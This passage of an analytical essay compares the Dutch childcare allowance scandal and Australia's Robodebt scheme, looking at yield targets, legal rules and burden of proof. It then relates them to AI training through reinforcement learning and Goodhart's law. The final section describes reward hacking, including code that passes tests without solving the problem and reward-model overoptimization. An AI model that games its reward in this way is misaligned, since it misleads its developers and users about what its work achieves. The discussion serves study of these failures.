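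Accounts differ on when withheld payments began to count toward the target. Van de Bospoort said that the ministries at first recognised only money the office had actually recovered, and that the office later persuaded them to include improper payments it had prevented. But the forecast in the business case was based on withheld advances from the beginning. She was not yet in management in 2013 and may have been repeating what colleagues told her, or the ministries may have applied a stricter rule than the plan did. If her account is right, the office made its target easier to reach by getting the definition changed. The change was also sensible, because the new checks were meant to prevent wrong payments.

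The office reported its results to the ministries in what officials called the fraud monitor. Until 2019, they called the agreement the "fraud business case". The inquiry noted the danger in this name, since anyone who read that the fraud business case brought in €25 million a year would naturally conclude that people were stealing at least that much.

### How better applications reduced the yield

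The fraud monitor measured wrong payments that staff had caught, but the ministries wanted fewer wrong payments to happen. The amount caught can rise while the total amount of wrong payments falls, or the reverse.

Suppose the office checks 10,000 applications and refuses 2,000 of them, worth €4,000 each, for a reported yield of €8 million. It then improves its website and starts getting data directly from day-care centres, so parents make fewer mistakes, and the next year only 1,000 of 10,000 applications are wrong. The state loses less money, but the yield falls to €4 million and the office appears to have done half as well. To get back to €8 million, it must check twice as many applications or choose ones worth twice as much.

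The office improved its website, exchanged data with childcare organisations and tried to contact parents before making decisions. Its enforcement staff believed that applications were getting better, and from 2015 fewer of them received a high risk score. When members of the inquiry asked Van de Bospoort whether the required yield had also come down, she said it had not.

In 2020 the state secretary told parliament that the measured yield drops as the office prevents incorrect applications, an explanation the Tweede Kamer inquiry quotes. The falling scores don't prove this, since they could also fall because an outdated model stops recognising errors.

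The designers of the business case wrote that people would apply more carefully once they noticed the stricter checks, and that this would save money too. They left these savings out of the figures, apparently to be cautious. This was prudent in a forecast, because it made the plan look slightly worse than it might turn out to be. But once the office had to report a yield every year, the same omission meant that it got no credit for errors it had prevented and still had to find others to replace them.

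The problem extended beyond allowances. The UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, had its own business case from 2013, with an expected net yield of €43 million. It later began taking income data automatically from payroll records, which left claimants little opportunity to misreport their earnings but made the promised yield harder to reach. Hans van der Vlist, the head of the tax investigation service, called such arrangements a completely perverse incentive, because an agency receives money to improve its supervision and gets into trouble when it succeeds.

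### The autumn of 2018

By September 2018 the Benefits Office had not raised enough to meet that year's target of €25 million. Its managers already wanted to drop the business case because they thought the calculation was out of date and had put their relationship with the ministries on the wrong basis. But only the ministries could release them from it, and missing the target might have meant losing the review teams or paying compensation.

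The managers decided to ask to be released from the target, but to hit it first to strengthen their position. Van de Bospoort explained this reasoning to the Tweede Kamer under oath. A committee member pointed out that missing the target would have been a good way to show that it was unrealistic. She agreed that it could have been, but said the managers had not considered it.

They also had not established why the yield was low. Van de Bospoort thought high staff turnover in the review teams was one cause, but she could not recall any thorough analysis. She said the measures they took were aimed only at reaching the target.

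The main measure was about 2,000 extra checks on allowances above €20,000 a year. The office chose these cases with a crude selection by allowance size instead of its trained model. Van de Bospoort had suggested this selection. She explained that some applications in any group will be wrong, and if those are large, the office can report a higher amount.

If one check in ten ended in a refusal, 2,000 checks on average childcare allowances of €4,000 would add €0.8 million to the yield. The same number of checks on allowances of €20,000 would add €4 million for roughly the same work, even though the families receiving them, most of them poor, would be no more likely to have made a mistake.

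The review teams were too small to do all this. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that managers took staff from the objections department to check 1,000 of the extra cases. Parents filed objections to ask the office to correct its decisions, and some objections had already waited far longer than the law allowed. In December 2018 the office deferred 1,950 objections by six weeks.

The deferral also helped the 2018 figures, as the inquiry noted. The office had to reverse its demand for repayment if a parent won an objection, and putting a case off until January moved any reversal into the next year. Van de Bospoort described the deferral only as a way to free up staff, and nothing in her testimony suggests that managers chose it for its effect on the accounts. She said the other options would have hurt the public more, and that parents received notice of the delay. But she also said that she had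 started from the need to reach the target, and had not properly weighed it against handling objections on time. Looking back, she felt uncomfortable that the managers had carried out their strategy at the expense of applicants.

It isn't entirely clear whether the effort succeeded. Van de Bospoort remembered that the office had always reached its target. In 2020, the state secretary told parliament that the tax administration had warned in 2018 of a shortfall that year. Both statements can be true if the warning came first and the extra checks closed the gap.

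### The four questions applied to the Benefits Office

In 2018 the Benefits Office met every part of the test for an optimizer. Its managers compared options for which cases to check and which departments to take staff from, and they chose according to the reported yield. When the yield from the model's list was too low, they switched to checking high allowances, and when they ran out of reviewers, they used the staff who handled objections.

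The evidence that results affected later choices is stronger in the Dutch case than for Robodebt. The Dutch office received regular reports on what its checks had yielded and reacted within months, whereas the Australian department had mostly pursued forecasts.

It is harder to show that the target drove the office's decisions between 2014 and 2017. If the office did reach €25 million every year, it may not have had to change much to do so. Managers pressed the review teams for more output in that period, but slow reviews would also have been a reason to do that. Managers could have concentrated from the start on high allowances, where checks brought in more money per case. They ordered extra checks on these only when the total was about to fall short, which suggests that they wanted to reach the required amount and had little interest in exceeding it.

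The managers' dislike of the target does not count against this, since a salesperson can hate a quota and still work to meet it. But their dislike does affect who should be counted as pursuing the target. The office looked for ways to reach the sum, while the ministries and the Finance Ministry's budget inspectors had arranged for the office to face consequences if it failed. It takes both facts to explain the extra checks.

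The office also faced pressure unrelated to the business case. Van de Bospoort told the Tweede Kamer that newspapers congratulated the tax investigators when they uncovered fraud, but when the Benefits Office did so, people concluded that it had been careless again. From 2013 to 2015 Rutte chaired a committee of ministers on fraud. The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) found that this committee had little influence on how the office treated parents, because the office had already toughened its approach before the committee first met. Rutte accepted that staff might have taken the committee's emphasis on fraud as encouragement to go too far. Several witnesses said that people inside the office regarded the checks on parents as ordinary supervision, not fraud enforcement.

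The target explains why managers turned to high allowances in September 2018, but it cannot explain the all-or-nothing reading, which the office adopted in December 2009, before the €180 million or the business case existed.

### "Moral corruption" and the motion of 2025

In March 2020 a government advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner criticised how the state had paid for the checks. The committee wrote that people would call it corruption if an official had to supplement his salary with the fines he imposed. It said that funding a whole organisation this way produced a form of "moral corruption", because the organisation gained an interest in cutting as many benefits as possible to avoid a budget deficit. The Tweede Kamer inquiry quotes the passage and reaches a similar conclusion, that such business cases encouraged agencies to keep checking until they had met their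 financial targets.

The committee's comparison describes the incentive fairly but makes the motive sound greedier than it was. Van de Bospoort said the office needed the reviewers to do its work properly and she was afraid of losing them, a reasonable concern that made the target influential.

Alexandra van Huffelen, the responding state secretary, agreed with the committee. In the answers recorded by Leijten and Van Huffelen, she wrote that it was undesirable for funding to depend on the actual proceeds of fighting fraud, because the budgeted amount could then become a target. But she defended weighing costs against benefits, which the law on public accounts supports and which helps the government spend money effectively. She added that the forecasts in such analyses only gave an idea of the results to expect and were not targets.

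This defence works for the €122.8 million, because no one had to pay if the office saved less, and a government that hires 200 people ought to ask what they will achieve. It does not work for the €33 million, because the tax administration had promised to make up any shortfall, as Van Huffelen conceded when she described the compensation clause. The ministries could have kept the cost-benefit analysis, paid for the teams in full and measured what share of their decisions was correct.

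Officials from the Finance Ministry and the other ministries eventually agreed to stop monitoring the yield. Parliament debated the inquiry's report in January 2025. In a motion, *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s*, Van Baarle, Dijk and Kostić (2025) blamed the €180 million target for creating the wrong incentives in government, with destructive consequences for parents. They asked the government to adopt a principle of setting no savings targets for fighting social security fraud.

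The motion passed on 21 January 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2025). Of the three parties behind the 2010 agreement, the CDA voted for it, and the VVD and PVV voted against it.

The motion's account of the history is too simple. The €180 million produced the first €25 million target for childcare, but the pressure in 2018 came from the business case, which had separate origins in the Bulgarian affair and the search for staff. The motion rules out a repeat of 2010, when a coalition booked a sum before anyone knew how to raise it. But it may not prevent another agreement like the one in 2013, which began as a cost-benefit analysis with a promise of compensation attached, because a future government could argue that such an agreement isn't a savings target.

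## How the harm divides between software, targets and law

The 2025 motion traced the harm to Dutch parents back to a savings target. A target can push an office to check more people, but it doesn't determine what happens to someone whose papers turn out to be incomplete. In the Netherlands that depended on how the Benefits Office and the courts read the law, and in Australia on what the department concluded when nobody answered its letter. Splitting the total into four parts helps to keep these causes apart:

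wrongful debt = people selected × share found to owe × amount wrongly claimed from each × share never corrected

The amount wrongly claimed is only the part above what a person owed. Suppose an agency selects 10,000 people and decides that 60 per cent owe money. If it overcharges those 6,000 people by an average of A$2,000 and never corrects 80 per cent of the excess, the wrongful debt is A$9.6 million.

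Because the parts multiply, blame does not divide into shares that add up to 100 per cent. If software lets an agency review ten times as many people, and a harsh legal rule makes each claim ten times as large, together they raise the total harm a hundredfold. Removing the software alone would prevent 90 per cent of the harm, and so would removing the rule alone. It is more useful to ask what drove each part, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

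Rough figures exist for Australia. Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cites 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, worth A$1.751 billion. That is roughly seven debts for every ten of the about 1.15 million reviews, at an average of A$2,200 per debt. The total overstates the wrongful part because some of these people had under-declared their income. The Dutch harm can only be described qualitatively, because several ways of selecting parents overlapped and a flat minimum payment of €30,000 is a poor guide to what each parent had wrongly lost.

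### How a missing payment became a full repayment

Dutch childcare law required parents to have a written contract that met a long list of conditions, but it did not specify what they would lose if they failed to meet one. That left the Benefits Office to interpret the law itself, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024). In December 2009 an employee wrote a memo about whether parents should lose some or all of their allowance if they used a childminder but didn't pay their own contribution, the part of the bill that the allowance doesn't cover.

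The memo's argument rested partly on a dictionary definition. The law calls the allowance a *tegemoetkoming*, which the memo took to mean a partial reimbursement. On that reading, a parent who pays nothing receives a full reimbursement, which the law does not provide for. Even if this is right, it applies only to parents who bore no cost, and does not justify taking the whole allowance from someone who paid half the contribution.

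The memo's other argument was mathematical. Suppose the bill is €10,000 and the allowance covers 90 per cent. The parent passes the €9,000 on to the childminder but never pays the remaining €1,000. The office could accept €9,000 as the real cost and recalculate, which gives an allowance of €8,100 and a contribution of €900. But the memo assumed that the parent would not pay that €900 either, so the office would have to recalculate again:

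€9,000 → €8,100 → €7,290 → … → less than €24

The office did not pay out allowances below €24, so the parent would end up with nothing. With these numbers it takes 57 recalculations.

The argument fails after the first step. The childminder has received €9,000. Once the parent repays €900 to the office, the state has covered €8,100 and the parent €900, which is the tenth that the scheme requires parents to pay. The later steps follow only if the parent never repays the €900.

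The office put its reasoning to the state advocate, the government's lawyer, who replied on 18 December 2009. The advocate wrote that a missing contribution could justify reducing the allowance, but that the office had to assess the circumstances of every case before concluding that a parent was entitled to nothing. The advocate also considered it arguable that the office could set the allowance to zero provisionally, as long as parents then had a chance to show what they had paid. The office chose to set it to zero whenever a parent could not prove that they had paid the whole contribution. The inquiry found that the office did not always let parents supply what was missing, so it sometimes set allowances to zero without meeting the advocate's condition.

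A separate rule made this much worse. Article 26 of the general law on allowances made parents liable for the entire sum owed under a revised decision. In 2008 the Council of State ruled, in a rent allowance case, that the office had no discretion to recover less. This did little damage when revisions were small. But when the office revised an allowance to zero, parents owed back everything it had already paid them, sometimes several years' worth.

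Suppose a parent with the same €10,000 bill pays only €500 of the €1,000 contribution. On a proportional reading, the real cost was €9,500 and the correct allowance was €8,550, so the parent must repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent must repay €9,000, twenty times as much.

The Council of State accepted the office's reading on 24 August 2011, in a case where the receipts showed a month but no date and nobody had recorded the hours of care. On 27 December 2012 it applied the same reading to parents who could account for part of their costs. A parent could also lose the whole allowance over a missing signature or a wrong date of birth. Some debts exceeded €100,000.

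Repayment terms added to the hardship of the debt itself. Parents whom the office accused of intent or gross negligence could not get a payment plan suited to their income, and had to repay within 24 months. On a debt of €30,000, that is €1,250 a month. Staff made this accusation against 920 people over twelve days in February 2016. To clear a backlog, they applied it to everyone with a childcare debt above €3,000 without looking at their cases.

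### The Appelbloesem case

De Appelbloesem was a childminding agency whose customers had allegedly not paid their own contribution. The customers relied on an arrangement in which the childminders, some of them grandparents, gave them the money as a gift. While the case was before the Council of State, officials at the tax administration began to worry about winning it.

On 2 October 2012 officials warned State Secretary Weekers that full recovery would leave a large group of parents owing one or two years' salary. He could recover everything anyway, let parents settle by paying the missing contribution, or leave the old cases alone and enforce the rule only from then on. The officials recommended the last option. Weekers preferred a settlement, and on 17 December he wrote "Ja" beside a plan to offer one on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, with no right of appeal.

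Two days later the Council of State ruled for the office. It rejected the gifts only because the grandparents had not signed for them, so parents with a properly signed gift could avoid the contribution in future. The officials called this a Pyrrhic victory. They now told Weekers that he had to follow the law and recover the full allowance, and suggested that he ask Lodewijk Asscher, the minister for social affairs, to repair the scheme.

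Asscher's officials advised him to keep the contribution system, since the highest court had just confirmed it. The tax administration held back the recoveries and kept asking, but by early April 2013 it had learned that Social Affairs would not change the rules in parents' favour. Peter Veld, the head of the tax administration, raised the consequences again on 28 May. Maarten Camps, a director-general at Social Affairs, thought recovery had to start, and it did in June. Veld told the Tweede Kamer inquiry that the lesson was that one sometimes has to stop and refuse.

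Weekers testified that he could not have shown leniency without Social Affairs because the law on allowances, unlike tax law, had no hardship clause. His testimony fits poorly with the December plan, in which he had agreed to depart from the law, although that plan also depended on talks with Social Affairs.

Given the dates, no target or model can explain all of this. Social Affairs had refused before *Brandpunt* broadcast its report on Bulgarian fraudsters, before Deloitte built the risk model and before anyone wrote the business case. The office adopted the all-or-nothing rule even earlier, almost a year before the coalition booked its €180 million.

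Money was still relevant. In 2008 the government decided to amend the childcare law to limit rising costs and misuse. By 2013 Social Affairs also had to meet its €25 million childcare target, and it had more to gain from recovery than the tax administration did because it paid for the allowance. But the reason for the refusal in the documents that the inquiry quotes is the wish to preserve the parental contribution. The passages it quotes from the 2009 memo are about definitions and arithmetic, not revenue.

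### The anti-fraud team's objection

Many accounts of the scandal begin in 2013 with a small anti-fraud unit called CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators). The tax administration set it up to investigate intermediaries, such as childminding agencies and tax advisers, that might be organising large-scale fraud. *Het verhaal van het CAF-team* (2023), published by the finance ministry staff's union NCF, disputes this version. The unit had the equivalent of about 12 full-time staff, handled 591 cases and had no power to stop or reclaim anyone's allowance. The Benefits Office put "CAF" codes on its own recoveries, including some that had nothing to do with the unit, so parents thought CAF was after them. The union also points out that the state compensates parents who got into trouble before 2013.

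The union is defending its members, but the 2009 memo and the 2011 ruling support its claim that the trouble started earlier. Its statement that the unit did not go after individual citizens is correct only in a narrow sense. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, after CAF investigated a childminding agency, the Benefits Office's management stopped the allowances of that agency's customers and told them to prove their entitlement. The unit did not make that decision, but its choice of agencies helped determine which parents the office would pursue.

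The NCF article also helps explain why a rule from 2009 became a national scandal only years later. Before 2013, politicians had wanted a small, cheap office that paid on time, so it checked few parents. A rule that multiplies each debt by twenty does limited damage when an office rarely applies it. The extra checks after 2013 exposed many more people to the rule, and those checks resulted partly from the business case, the model and CAF.

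### How silence became a debt in Australia

Australia's law was not the source of the problem. Before Robodebt, the department accepted that it had to establish a debt before pursuing it. Under Robodebt, it pursued debts without real evidence. Carney, who ruled against averaged debts as a tribunal member in 2017, argues that the scheme was unlawful both because it used averaged income and because it reversed the burden of proof and ignored the required standard.

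The department moved the work of checking from its staff to the recipients. The letters made that work harder, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*. They left out the compliance helpline's number and did not explain that people could ask for more time or for an officer's help.

If someone did not reply, the department averaged their income and treated any overpayment it claimed as a debt, because nobody had contradicted it. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024) write in *Robodebt* that the agency recovered "what it asserted to be overpayments" from people who failed to comply.

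Silence would be good evidence of a debt if people who owed money were far more likely to ignore a letter than people who didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 people who receive a letter owe something. If 60 per cent of those who owe and 60 per cent of those who don't stay silent, the silent group contains 180 people who owe money and 420 who don't. The share who owe is still 30 per cent, so silence adds no information. If instead 80 per cent of those who owe and 50 per cent of the others stay silent, the silent group contains 240 people who owe money and 350 who don't. Even then, someone who ignores the letter probably owes nothing, and their silence can't show how much they earned in a particular fortnight.

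The department's defenders could fairly justify asking recipients about their earnings, on the grounds that people know their own earnings better than an agency does and that a benefits system cannot function if recipients may ignore its questions. These are weaker reasons for deciding against people who do not answer, particularly about wages from years earlier that the department could have obtained from employers.

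The burden of proof affected two of the four factors. It raised the share of people found to owe money, and probably also the share of errors that nobody corrected, because a person who never saw the first letter, or could not cope with it, was unlikely to appeal the debt. The people least able to respond were therefore more likely both to receive a false debt and to keep it.

Those who did appeal could not stop the scheme, because the department corrected their debts without changing the method. Carney adds that the Ombudsman failed to scrutinise the scheme's legality and that parliamentary committees lacked the staff and expert advice to find the flaw. He contrasts this with 1977, when the High Court took only months to settle a case about unemployment payments that the government was withholding over the summer until the next school year began.

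### What drove each factor

| Factor | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | A savings estimate that covered the whole backlog, and software that could process it | The high-allowance selection, the risk model, investigations of agencies and, in 2018, the yield target |
| Share found to owe | Averaging and the treatment of silence, both contrary to the law | Heavy demands for proof, combined with the all-or-nothing rule |
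| Amount wrongly claimed | The averaging formula and the 10 per cent penalty | Mainly the all-or-nothing rule |
| Share never corrected | Unanswered letters, concealed legal advice and tribunal rulings that the department ignored | Court rulings that upheld the rule until 2019, and delays in handling objections |

For Australia, there is direct evidence of what would have happened without the software, because staff averaged people's income by hand for a year before the online system opened. The department had set that year's extra manual reviews at 100,000. Continuing at that rate until November 2019 would have produced about 430,000 reviews instead of 1.15 million. This figure is an inference. It could be too low, because the department might have hired more staff to meet its savings estimate, or too high, because officers who saw case after case collapse might have objected.

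Without the savings estimate, the scheme would probably have been smaller and somewhat more accurate, though this is harder to judge. Some form of averaging might still have gone ahead, because the proposal began as an attempt to simplify reviews. But Withnell objected to Whitecross's narrower use of averaging because of the lack of staff and the loss of savings. Without the estimate, only the staffing objection would have remained.

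Obeying the law would have prevented the most harm. If the department had required evidence of earnings in each fortnight, it could still have used averaging to flag people for review, but not to create debts. It would also have reviewed fewer people, since collecting payslips takes time. This inference is fairly safe because the manual reviews before 2015 worked in much the same way and produced few complaints about averaging.

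In the Netherlands, removing the risk model would probably have had more effect on which parents suffered than on how many did. The model sent parents to staff who applied the all-or-nothing rule, but the office could have selected parents by cruder methods, and it was already reducing allowances to zero before the model existed. Scoring childcare applicants by nationality was a wrong in itself, and without the model the office would not have done it in this way.

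Without the business case, managers would almost certainly not have ordered 2,000 extra checks in the autumn of 2018, because they ordered them to reach the target. The office might also have had fewer reviewers from 2013 onwards, but neither change would have helped the Appelbloesem parents.

Without the all-or-nothing rule, the same checks on the same parents would have produced much smaller debts, such as €450 instead of €9,000. This is the most secure of the Dutch counterfactuals because it depends more on arithmetic than on guesses about how officials would have behaved.

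Courts could have reduced the harm sooner. From 2013, Dutch claimants of other benefits who failed to report information correctly normally faced a fine equal to the whole overpayment. The highest court for those benefits objected late in 2014. Municipalities recognised reduced blame in 800 cases that year and 4,220 in 2015, according to the Tweede Kamer inquiry. The Council of State did not give parents comparable relief until 2019.

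Carney imagines a lawful scheme otherwise identical to Robodebt, and doubts that anything short of a change of government would have ended it under the safeguards of the time. The Dutch scandal comes close to being a real example of such a scheme. From 2011 to 2019 parents faced a rule that the highest court considered lawful, and winning the argument that it was unfair did not get their money back.

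### Was Robodebt a technological failure?

The sociologist Paul Henman argued in a 2025 paper, *Robodebt Cultures and Useful Idiots*, that Robodebt was not a "techno-failure". Carney places the paper among research that blames a public service too eager to please its ministers. He thinks it was a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, because it mostly took an existing data match and removed the human investigation that used to follow.

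Others reached similar conclusions earlier. Graycar and Masters, in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, quote the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel, who wrote that the technology worked very effectively and the problem was the policy. Whiteford called the scheme intentional rather than a mistake in design or implementation.

The manual year is strong evidence for this position, as is the fact that fixing the software's ordinary bugs would have left most averaged debts in place. But the software mattered even though it did not fail, because it applied its designers' bad instructions to hundreds of thousands of people whom staff would not have reached. Henman's argument therefore fits the share of people found to owe money and the amounts they owed much better than it fits the number of people selected.

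### Software and organisation together

*Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2022) allows for both software and institutional causes. It describes organisations as working within several kinds of limits, which the University of Queensland article summarises: a system's design limits what it can do, management policies limit what staff can do, and political and cultural biases limit how well managers can reason. In Robodebt, all of these limits were tight at once. The formula could not handle casual work, staff no longer checked its results, and the leadership saw welfare debt in terms of fraud and financial targets. The department's risk plan listed a shortage of resources but not the possible effect on the public. Later, political and economic commitments made the scheme hard to abandon.

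This matches how the four factors multiply, since a crude formula, mass processing and a reversed burden of proof each made the others more harmful. It also explains why an engineer and a lawyer could examine the same scheme and each find a sufficient cause.

The weak point in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' account is the idea of tunnel vision. Officials with tunnel vision fail to see a problem, but several officials in this case had seen it and written it down. *Ignoring harm, saving face* (2025), a study of senior public servants and the scheme, found that executives went to great lengths to keep such knowledge off the record. They cast doubt on legal advice and sidelined people who raised concerns. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published before the Royal Commission had heard its evidence, and their account needs to give more weight to concealment so that it doesn't attribute to "the system"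 choices that particular people made.

### Can an institution be one agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be an agent. To qualify, it must have something like beliefs and goals, and be able to act on them reasonably consistently. Its members and procedures can together produce this pattern without a separate group mind. List and Pettit also hold that a group's responsibility does not cancel that of its members.

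Consistency is harder for groups than it seems, because individually consistent opinions can add up to a contradiction. The legal position of Robodebt in March 2015 makes a good illustration, if one adds an imaginary outsider who knew all the facts:

| | Will the scheme use averaging? | Does averaging need new legislation? | Does the scheme need new legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Services | Yes | No | No |
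| Social Services | No | Yes | No |
| Informed outsider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict one another, even though each party's answers are consistent. No one took such a vote, and the table simplifies the views of officials who disagreed among themselves. But the two departments did let through a proposal stating that legislation was unnecessary, and they accepted this for incompatible reasons. Social Services believed that averaging had been dropped, while at least some people at Human Services believed that it was legal.

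A single agent in List and Pettit's sense should have been able to put these beliefs together and notice the conflict, but the Australian government did not behave like one on this question. Human Services on its own is a better candidate, since its officials kept a stable aim and removed obstacles to it. The Dutch state is also hard to treat as a single agent in the Appelbloesem case, where the tax administration wanted leniency, Social Affairs wanted recovery, and the outcome depended on which ministry could say no.

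An optimizer does not need to be an agent in this demanding sense. The Benefits Office could compare ways of reaching its target yield, and switch when one fell short, even if it had no unified view of anything else. List and Pettit's theory is most useful for deciding whom to hold responsible, and it is also a reason not to treat "the government" as one mind with one objective.

### The case that nothing was optimizing

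A sceptic could argue that there is no optimizer to find, because the harm didn't require anyone to pursue a numerical target. On this view, people were hurt because ministers believed that welfare recipients needed stricter policing, officials did what they had done every year, and courts approved it.

There is good evidence that conviction played a role. In January 2012 the Council of State told the Dutch cabinet that fraud implies intent, and advised it to stop using the word for every failure to report information. The cabinet replied that fraud was a social concept, not a legal one, and kept the broader meaning. A project leader at Social Affairs later told the Tweede Kamer inquiry that she knew of no scientific study showing that the higher fines would reduce fraud. She said the main motive was to establish that fraud must not pay. Municipal organisations had warned that the law would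 cost more than it brought in, and a government that cared only about yield would have wanted to know whether they were right.

Habit also explains a good deal, since people can add a compliance measure every year without comparing it with anything. But Priergaard's *Not my debt* describes this habit as part of a continuing drive for savings. An office that must find new savings each year is responding to a score, even if it always looks for them in the same place.

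The Appelbloesem case is the sceptic's best evidence. An office trying to maximise recoveries would have welcomed a ruling that let it reclaim entire allowances. Instead, tax officials spent about eight months looking for ways to avoid doing so. They gave in because Social Affairs would not change its position and they believed the law required them to reclaim the full amount.

Conviction, habit and court rulings do much less to explain why Withnell complained that a more accurate method would not achieve A$1.2 billion, or why Dutch managers decided to check large allowances when their yield fell short. In both cases officials had alternatives and referred to a sum of money when choosing. So the sceptic is largely right about the rule that made Dutch debts so large, but wrong about some of the most important decisions on whom to pursue.

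## Whether the comparison with AI training holds

Withnell and the Dutch managers compared plans by how much money each would bring in. AI developers have automated a similar choice. A training program compares a model's answers by a score and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. How closely the scandals resemble AI training depends on which part of them is compared to the AI. The agency is a better match than the software, which writers have mostly chosen, and the government corresponds to the developer who chooses the score.

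### How training raises a reward

A language model first learns to predict text, and often to imitate sample answers. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which trains the model on its own attempts. In one common form, each round has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a number, the *reward*.
3. The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, so that answers with an above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.
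4. The adjusted model goes on to the next batch of problems.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a programming problem, and two of them pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The procedure makes the two solutions above that average more likely and the six below it less likely. If one of the two solves the problem and the other passes without solving it, both earn the same reward.

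*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as a search for the policy with the highest expected reward, where a policy is a rule for turning a situation into an action. That policy need not be the one the developers had in mind. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model gets a high reward in a way its developers did not want.

Many tasks have no test that a program can run. To train a model to give helpful answers, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second model to predict those preferences and use its predictions as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that such a reward model is only a proxy for what people prefer. If training optimizes its score too hard, the main model may find answers that score well but people would dislike. Developers usually penalize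 the main model for moving too far from its starting version.

The damage often appears only after a period of real improvement. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions to satisfy a marking scheme. At first, its score under the scheme (the proxy) rose together with a more trustworthy score that played no part in training. The trustworthy score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy climbed to 72 per cent. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023, in an experiment using a fixed scoring model in place of human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true score in that experiment rose roughly with the square root of a measure of the model's distance from its starting point, then declined.

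*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other curves that an imperfect reward can produce, including steady improvement, decline from the start, and decline followed by recovery. Which one occurs depends on how the errors in the measure relate to the options that selection favours.

### Choosing the best of many imperfect scores

A simple model shows why errors matter more as selection gets stronger:

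measure = goal + error

Each option has a true value (the goal) and an error, and the person or program choosing sees only their sum (the measure). Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The measure then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the option with the highest measure scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Because the goal and the error contribute equally to the variation, on average half of that score is true value and half is error.

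| Options compared | Average score of the best | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The errors average zero across all the options, but the winner's error is favourable on average, because a favourable error makes an option more likely to come first. The winner's score therefore overstates its value, and the gap widens as the number of options grows. But the winner's true value also rises, so choosing from a million options still gives a better result than choosing from ten. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed.

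It can be much stronger when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. For example, an agency might have 10,000 files, with true overpayments spread evenly between zero and A$3,000. Its estimates are within A$200 of the truth, except in 20 randomly scattered files where they are A$15,000 too high. If the agency pursues the people with the highest half of the estimates, they owe A$2,250 on average. If it pursues only the top 100, they owe nearly A$2,700 on average. If it pursues only the top 20, it selects exactly the people whose files contain the huge errors, and they owe A$1,500 on average, the same as people chosen at random.

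El-Mhamdi and Hoang's general result is that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. They suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when errors are of this sort. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, the limit is selecting the top 49 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

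In the example, the huge errors fell on people at random. In Robodebt they were more likely to fall on people who had earned a good salary before they claimed and had declared everything correctly. If the 20 people with the huge errors owed nothing, the agency would collect only false debts from its top 20 files. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied errors that depend on the goal in this way and constructed a case in which the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. With one choice of parameters, doubling an already high threshold for the measure cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. Thinner tails made the fall steeper in this case, so avoiding extreme errors is not enough if the errors are concentrated on the wrong people.

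A fixed formula does not drift in this way. Sending half a million letters instead of one spreads the averaging error to more people but does not increase anyone's false debt. The half-year worker in the earlier example still has a false debt of A$5,850. *Optimizing the Score* describes the extreme case, where a measure always overstates the goal by the same amount. Such a measure ranks every option correctly, so no amount of selection can make the result worse.

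The errors in averaged income varied from person to person, so selection could exploit them. Officials, not the averaging formula, did the selecting. They chose averaging over payslips partly for its yield, and they wrote the rule that ranked people by the size of their discrepancies.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the strong form of Goodhart's law may apply to almost any algorithm that changes its own environment, even one without machine learning. Their example is a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes and then responds to the new tastes. Robodebt had no such feedback loop, because a debt letter sent in 2017 could not change the payroll records of 2011. The Dutch risk model could have had one, since its selections supplied some of its later training cases, but the office seldom retrained it.

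### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The formula treats the errors as given, but in practice people can also create them. This is why *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a measure can separate it from its goal.

The table shows the *regressional* variant, in which choosing a high score also means choosing a favourable error. It occurs with any inexact measure, however well designed.

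The *extremal* variant occurs when selection moves into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. When the Australian department raised a debt before 2015, there had usually been an overpayment, because an officer had first looked for payslips or payroll records. To reach A$1.2 billion, the department had to include hundreds of thousands of files that nobody would check in this way, so the reliability of the earlier debts was no reason to trust the new ones.

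In the *causal* variant, someone's intervention breaks the connection between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who raises pupils' grades by changing them, which teaches the pupils nothing. Postponing Dutch parents' objections until January had a similar effect on the 2018 yield, although the managers apparently did it to free up staff.

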